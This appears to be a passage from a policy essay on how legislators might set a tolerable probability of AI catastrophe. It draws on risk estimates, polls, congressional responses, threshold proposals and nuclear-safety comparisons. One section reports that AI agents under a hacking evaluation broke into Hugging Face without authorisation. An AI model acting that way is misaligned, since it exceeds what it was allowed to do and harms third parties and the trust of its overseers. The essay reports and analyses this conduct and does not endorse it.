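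The most quoted figure comes from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In 2025 he put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a similar estimate from him, a 10 to 25 per cent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". Neither phrase necessarily means that everyone dies.

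| Who | Stated probability | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within ten years |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 25% | AI's future going "really, really badly", with no date |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | AI causing human extinction, with no date |
| Elon Musk, xAI | Up to 20% | The same |
| AI researchers in a 2023 survey | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" |

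Hubinger's is the only figure here with a deadline, so it is the only one that converts into a yearly risk:

1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 1.05% per year, or about 1 in 95

That is about a hundred times the yearly risk of death that Britain's nuclear regulator treats as unacceptable for a member of the public. Amodei's 25 per cent would be about 1 in 35 a year if he meant the next ten years, and about 1 in 260 if he meant the next 75.

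MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that a panel of experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to each have more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as usual. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that the number fell to five with practical safeguards, and quotes an MIT researcher as saying that the nuclear power or aviation industries would treat such risks as "intolerable". But the panel counted $100 billion of financial damage as a catastrophe even if nobody died, and nuclear limits on deaths don't cover that.

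These figures are all opinions and vary with who gives them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question as the 2023 survey to people who had come to a talk at Harvard. Their median answer was about 50 per cent, ten times the researchers' median. Some commentators suspected Anthropic of marketing through fear, because Hubinger's post came weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, replies in NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* that Sam Altman was warning of extinction before OpenAI existed, when he had nothing to sell. Franzen doubts the danger and worries more about people using AI to oppress and kill others.

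Politicians can use the figures whether or not they are accurate. A senator who quotes Amodei's one-in-four estimate hasn't said that any number of deaths is acceptable, because the estimate is Amodei's. Developers have in effect done the unpopular task of naming a probability, so legislators can attack it without proposing a lower one.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while being tested on their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried it out. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

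The attack met the first of Arnold's conditions for traceability much better than a forecast does. Voters could see without a study that something had gone wrong, and they could name the company. They would have had more trouble connecting the attack to a legislator, because no member of Congress had voted to tolerate a certain number of break-ins. Members could therefore act as investigators. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI in September, much as members of Congress had summoned the head of the Consumer Product Safety Commission over asbestos in hairdryers.

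The attack also drew attention to hacking. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects the new Congress to concentrate on cybersecurity because of recent breaches by AI agents. The bills it lists would require companies to report incidents and would let victims sue. Members can vote for both measures without deciding how many deaths to accept.

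Some people in the industry expect Congress to act only after a much larger shock. In Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Russell recalls an unnamed chief executive who thought governments would not step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" and considered that the best case. Russell puts Chernobyl's toll at about 4,000 lives. The remark is second-hand, but it was still consistent with events in early December, when AP found no clear consensus in Congress on which ideas could become law.

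### Data centres and catastrophe in the polls

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026, and much of the commentary credited anger about AI. The most cited evidence is an NBC exit poll in which 23 per cent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called them a "major" factor, according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*. The economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy all ranked higher. Crowell & Moring describe the combined 56 per cent as referring to "AI and data centers", a broader phrase that may bring to mind electricity bills, lost jobs or the end of the world.

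CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) describes another exit poll of thousands of voters, interviewed at polling places and in the weeks before the election. Most of them thought AI does more harm than good, and people with that view opposed having a data centre nearby. The poll does not show what harm voters had in mind.

*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), published in The Conversation, reports on a survey of 1,000 American adults in August. Sixty-five per cent opposed data centres in their communities, and people explained why in their own words. The environment came up in 28 per cent of the answers, quality of life in 15 per cent and utility costs in 10 per cent. Another 13 per cent expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Fear of a catastrophe could explain some of the answers in that last group, but few of the others.

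Data centres are also an unusually easy target for voters. Unlike a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, each one has an address and needs a permit, so neighbours can see the effect and find out which official approved it. Citizens could often decide directly, and they sided against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures, though The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* notes that other counts differ.

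The polls about AI's dangers are less specific. In September, an AP-NORC poll found that 64 per cent of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast", a view people could hold for many reasons. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. One reason may be that many people don't expect AI to become that capable. In a YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults in late October 2025, 61 per cent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, according to Android Central. Both studies came before the attack on Hugging Face and Coxon's resignation, so opinion may have changed since.

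A candidate who read these results would probably campaign against a data centre. She would find little evidence that voters want a limit on the probability of catastrophe or would punish her for opposing one.

### How much risk people say they would accept

Surveys rarely ask people what chance of catastrophe they would tolerate. An Australian one did in 2025, and Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, describes the answers of its 933 participants:

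| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| How safe should AI be? | 94% said at least as safe as commercial aviation |
| Would you accept a 1% risk of catastrophe if AI solved climate change and added 20 years to people's lives? | Half would not |
| Would you delay advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% would |

Noetel puts deaths in commercial aviation at about 150 a year and the risk from AI at no less than 4,000 times that, which would be 600,000 expected deaths a year. A limit on extinction risk that matched aviation would be extremely strict:

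150 deaths per year ÷ 8,200,000,000 people ≈ 1 in 55 million per year

Yet half of the same people did not rule out a 1 per cent risk in exchange for very large benefits. If the catastrophe killed everyone, a 1 per cent risk would mean 82 million expected deaths. It is hard to write one law that fits both answers. People seem to want a very strict standard when a question mentions only safety, and a much looser one when it also mentions longer lives. Tetlock, Mellers and Scoblic would expect this of a pseudo-sacred value.

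The third question is the most encouraging for a legislator. It asked ordinary people to choose between two probabilities of catastrophe, and most chose the lower one despite the wait. They only had to prefer 0.5 per cent to 5 per cent, not approve of it. A bill that replaced a published estimate with a lower limit would offer voters a similar choice. But voters, unlike survey participants, could hear an opponent of the bill calculate that 0.5 per cent of humanity is 41 million people.

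### Responses in Washington

On 29 September President Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord for internal and external auditors to assess the safety of AI systems. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. This fits Weaver's strategy of passing the buck, since the president could blame a company that broke its promise. But a politician who wanted to avoid blame would not sign the accord in person or argue openly against regulation. Trump opposes regulation because he thinks AI matters for global competition and the stock market, and he seems to expect more credit for growth than blame for an accident.

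The White House had also sent Congress a legislative framework in March. AP's summary covers children, electricity costs, intellectual property, censorship and education. Emphasizing those subjects can redefine the issue, another of Weaver's strategies, because members can then vote for an AI law that has nothing to do with mass deaths. But voters worry about children and electricity bills, so the White House may simply be responding to those concerns.

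A clearer case of limiting the agenda came when Senator Ted Cruz said any committee vote on AI safety would have to wait until after the November election. The delay spared members a recorded vote just before they faced voters, though negotiators had not agreed on a text either. Irreplaceable, a new advocacy group, instead calls for a halt to all frontier AI development, which its director says would give Congress time to write a good law. The public bears the risk if Congress waits while development continues, whereas a halt would place the burden on companies and would-be users.

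Texas governor Greg Abbott had said that his state would be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he tried to follow public opinion by announcing that it would stop issuing permits for data centres. His Democratic opponent called it a pause "in name only" and beat him. His defeat suggests that a late change of position offers limited protection when opponents can quote the earlier one, though this is weak evidence because it is a single case and Republicans lost widely that year.

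*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts the new Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. Incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and chip exports. It is too early to tell whether their hearings will establish who failed or find a scapegoat. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus that plans to assess the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress. A joint assessment would spread the blame for whatever Congress did next across both parties.

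A dispute over committees is evidence against the theory that legislators hand off issues to avoid blame. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries declined in October to rule out a special panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their own jurisdictions. If AI were mainly a source of blame, they should have been glad to give up the issue. They apparently expect credit, or at least influence, from keeping it.

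The safety plans for the new Congress delegate heavily to agencies and officials. According to Crowell & Moring, various members would have a federal standards institute test models, let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown, or create an independent AI agency. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to add audits of systems that help build their successors. Representative Ro Khanna plans criminal penalties for employees who deploy unauthorised models. None of the frontier-safety plans the firm describes includes a tolerated probability of catastrophe.

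Gilman reports that in 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model three days after release, because tests had shown alarming hacking abilities, and that the government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. The department thus visibly judged the model too dangerous and then safe enough, without a published risk limit against which anyone could check either decision.

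### Risk thresholds and who should set them

The case for a published limit predates the events of 2026. In 2024 Koessler and colleagues gave a template under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of damage must not increase by more than Y percentage points. If X were $1 billion and Y were 0.1, a system could add up to $1 million of expected damage from crimes of that size. The template leaves X and Y blank. Companies would set them for now and regulators eventually, so company managers would answer for the first numbers and an agency for later ones. The main objection is still that current risk estimates are unreliable.

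*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) asked experts who should decide on such thresholds. The team came from Oxford, the OECD and the Centre for the Governance of AI, and its lead author had also worked on the 2024 paper. Of the 379 people invited in September and October 2024, 166 took part, but only about 127 answered this question. Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree).

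| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A panel of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | +1.08 |
| Governments and AI companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies now, governments eventually | −1.03 |
| AI companies alone | −1.43 |

The experts' second-lowest choice resembles the path that Koessler and colleagues recommended. The experts wanted many groups to advise whoever sets the thresholds, but they rated advice from the general public lowest, at +0.66, below advice from AI companies at +1.12. Some warned that the public lacks the technical knowledge to help. That concern is fair when measuring a model's abilities but weak when deciding how many deaths to accept.

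Participants moderately supported numerical thresholds (+0.62), but 32 per cent neither agreed nor disagreed, the highest share for any of the 98 statements. They were evenly split on whether a model that exceeds a risk threshold should automatically stay off the market. Schuett and colleagues caution that participants were never asked whether thresholds were a good idea, so the survey may overstate support for them.

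A panel would make it hard to hold anybody responsible. If its limit proved too loose, the companies could blame the academics and the government could blame the companies, and voters could remove only the government. The experts' greatest worry about setting thresholds was conflicts of interest (+1.54), which a panel that includes AI companies would have. A legislature could reduce both problems by voting on the panel's figure, much as Congress kept the power to reject a commission's list of base closures.

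### A publicly fixed failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes something closer to a public vote. Approving an AI system would take a political step and a technical one. First, a "competent authority" publicly sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of conditions in which it applies. Then the developer tests the system on random variations of realistic inputs and calculates an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes only if that bound is no higher than the limit.

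Levy and Perl give the example of a car that brakes automatically for pedestrians. The authority sets a limit of one failure in a billion hours, borrowed from aviation, and divides it among causes such as glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise, according to how often each occurs. They compare the choice to setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some deaths in return for mobility. They consider an explicit figure "more honest" than an implicit one.

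The authority would be accountable for the limit and the developer for meeting it, so neither could shift its responsibility to the other. But Levy and Perl leave open who the authority is and how it should consult the public, which they call a question of governance. A legislature could set the limit itself or delegate the task to an agency, but delegating would again let legislators avoid voting on how many deaths are acceptable.

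The main objection is that the test was not designed for catastrophes. It measures ordinary malfunctions within known conditions and excludes deliberate attacks, whereas the worst AI scenarios involve terrorists, or systems that behave in ways nobody tested. Even for ordinary malfunctions, very low limits are expensive to verify. Levy and Perl use a formula called Hoeffding's inequality to work out how many samples a developer needs. To measure a failure rate to within one in a billion with 99 per cent confidence, the formula gives:

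ln(100) ÷ (2 × 0.000000001²) ≈ 2.3 billion billion samples

At a million samples a second, that would take about 73,000 years. A simpler test that allows no failures would need about 4.6 billion. That many is practical for testing whether a model recognises pedestrians in images, but nobody can run billions of independent trials of whether a model helps to start a pandemic.

### Russell's comparison with nuclear power

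In New Delhi in February 2026, Russell compared the risk of extinction from AI with the limits on nuclear accidents, according to Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026). He said European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million a year. He said AI companies publicly put the risk of extinction at 10 to 20 per cent, and some of their engineers privately put it at 60 or 70 per cent. He concluded that the industry was "off by a factor of 10 to 50 million".

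His figures don't quite match. Risks of 10 and 70 per cent are 1 million and 7 million times a limit of one in 10 million. A factor of 10 million to 50 million would fit a stricter limit of about one in 100 million. The companies' estimates also aren't yearly. In Britain, one in 10 million is the lower of two limits for accidents that kill 100 or more people, and the upper limit is a hundred times looser. Even so, a 10 per cent risk spread over 75 years comes to about 1 in 700 a year, more than a hundred times the looser limit.

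If a legislature adopted Russell's nuclear figure for extinction, the law would allow:

8,200,000,000 people × 1/10,000,000 per year = 820 expected deaths per year

A limit of one in 100 million would allow 82 deaths a year, fewer than occur in commercial aviation. Either limit would satisfy, or come fairly close to satisfying, most of the Australians who wanted AI to be about as safe as flying.

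Russell wants governments to impose the limit and developers to prove that they meet it. He told NDTV that the world needs a "barrier across the track" that a company may cross only after demonstrating that its system is safe, as aircraft makers must. He said in The Straits Times' *AI ‘arms race’ risks human extinction, warns top computing expert* that a government is guilty of "a total dereliction of duty" if it lets companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth.

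The strongest objection is that no developer could meet the limit. It would take about 30 million years to show from experience alone, with 95 per cent confidence, that the yearly risk was below one in 10 million. A company would therefore need a theoretical safety argument that experts accepted, and Hubinger says that Anthropic has no plan for controlling superintelligence. A supporter of the limit could reply that developers' inability to meet it is a reason to wait. But members of Congress who voted for the limit would in practice be voting to stop the most advanced AI work, and they would have to defend giving up medicines and investment as well as accepting the 820 expected deaths.
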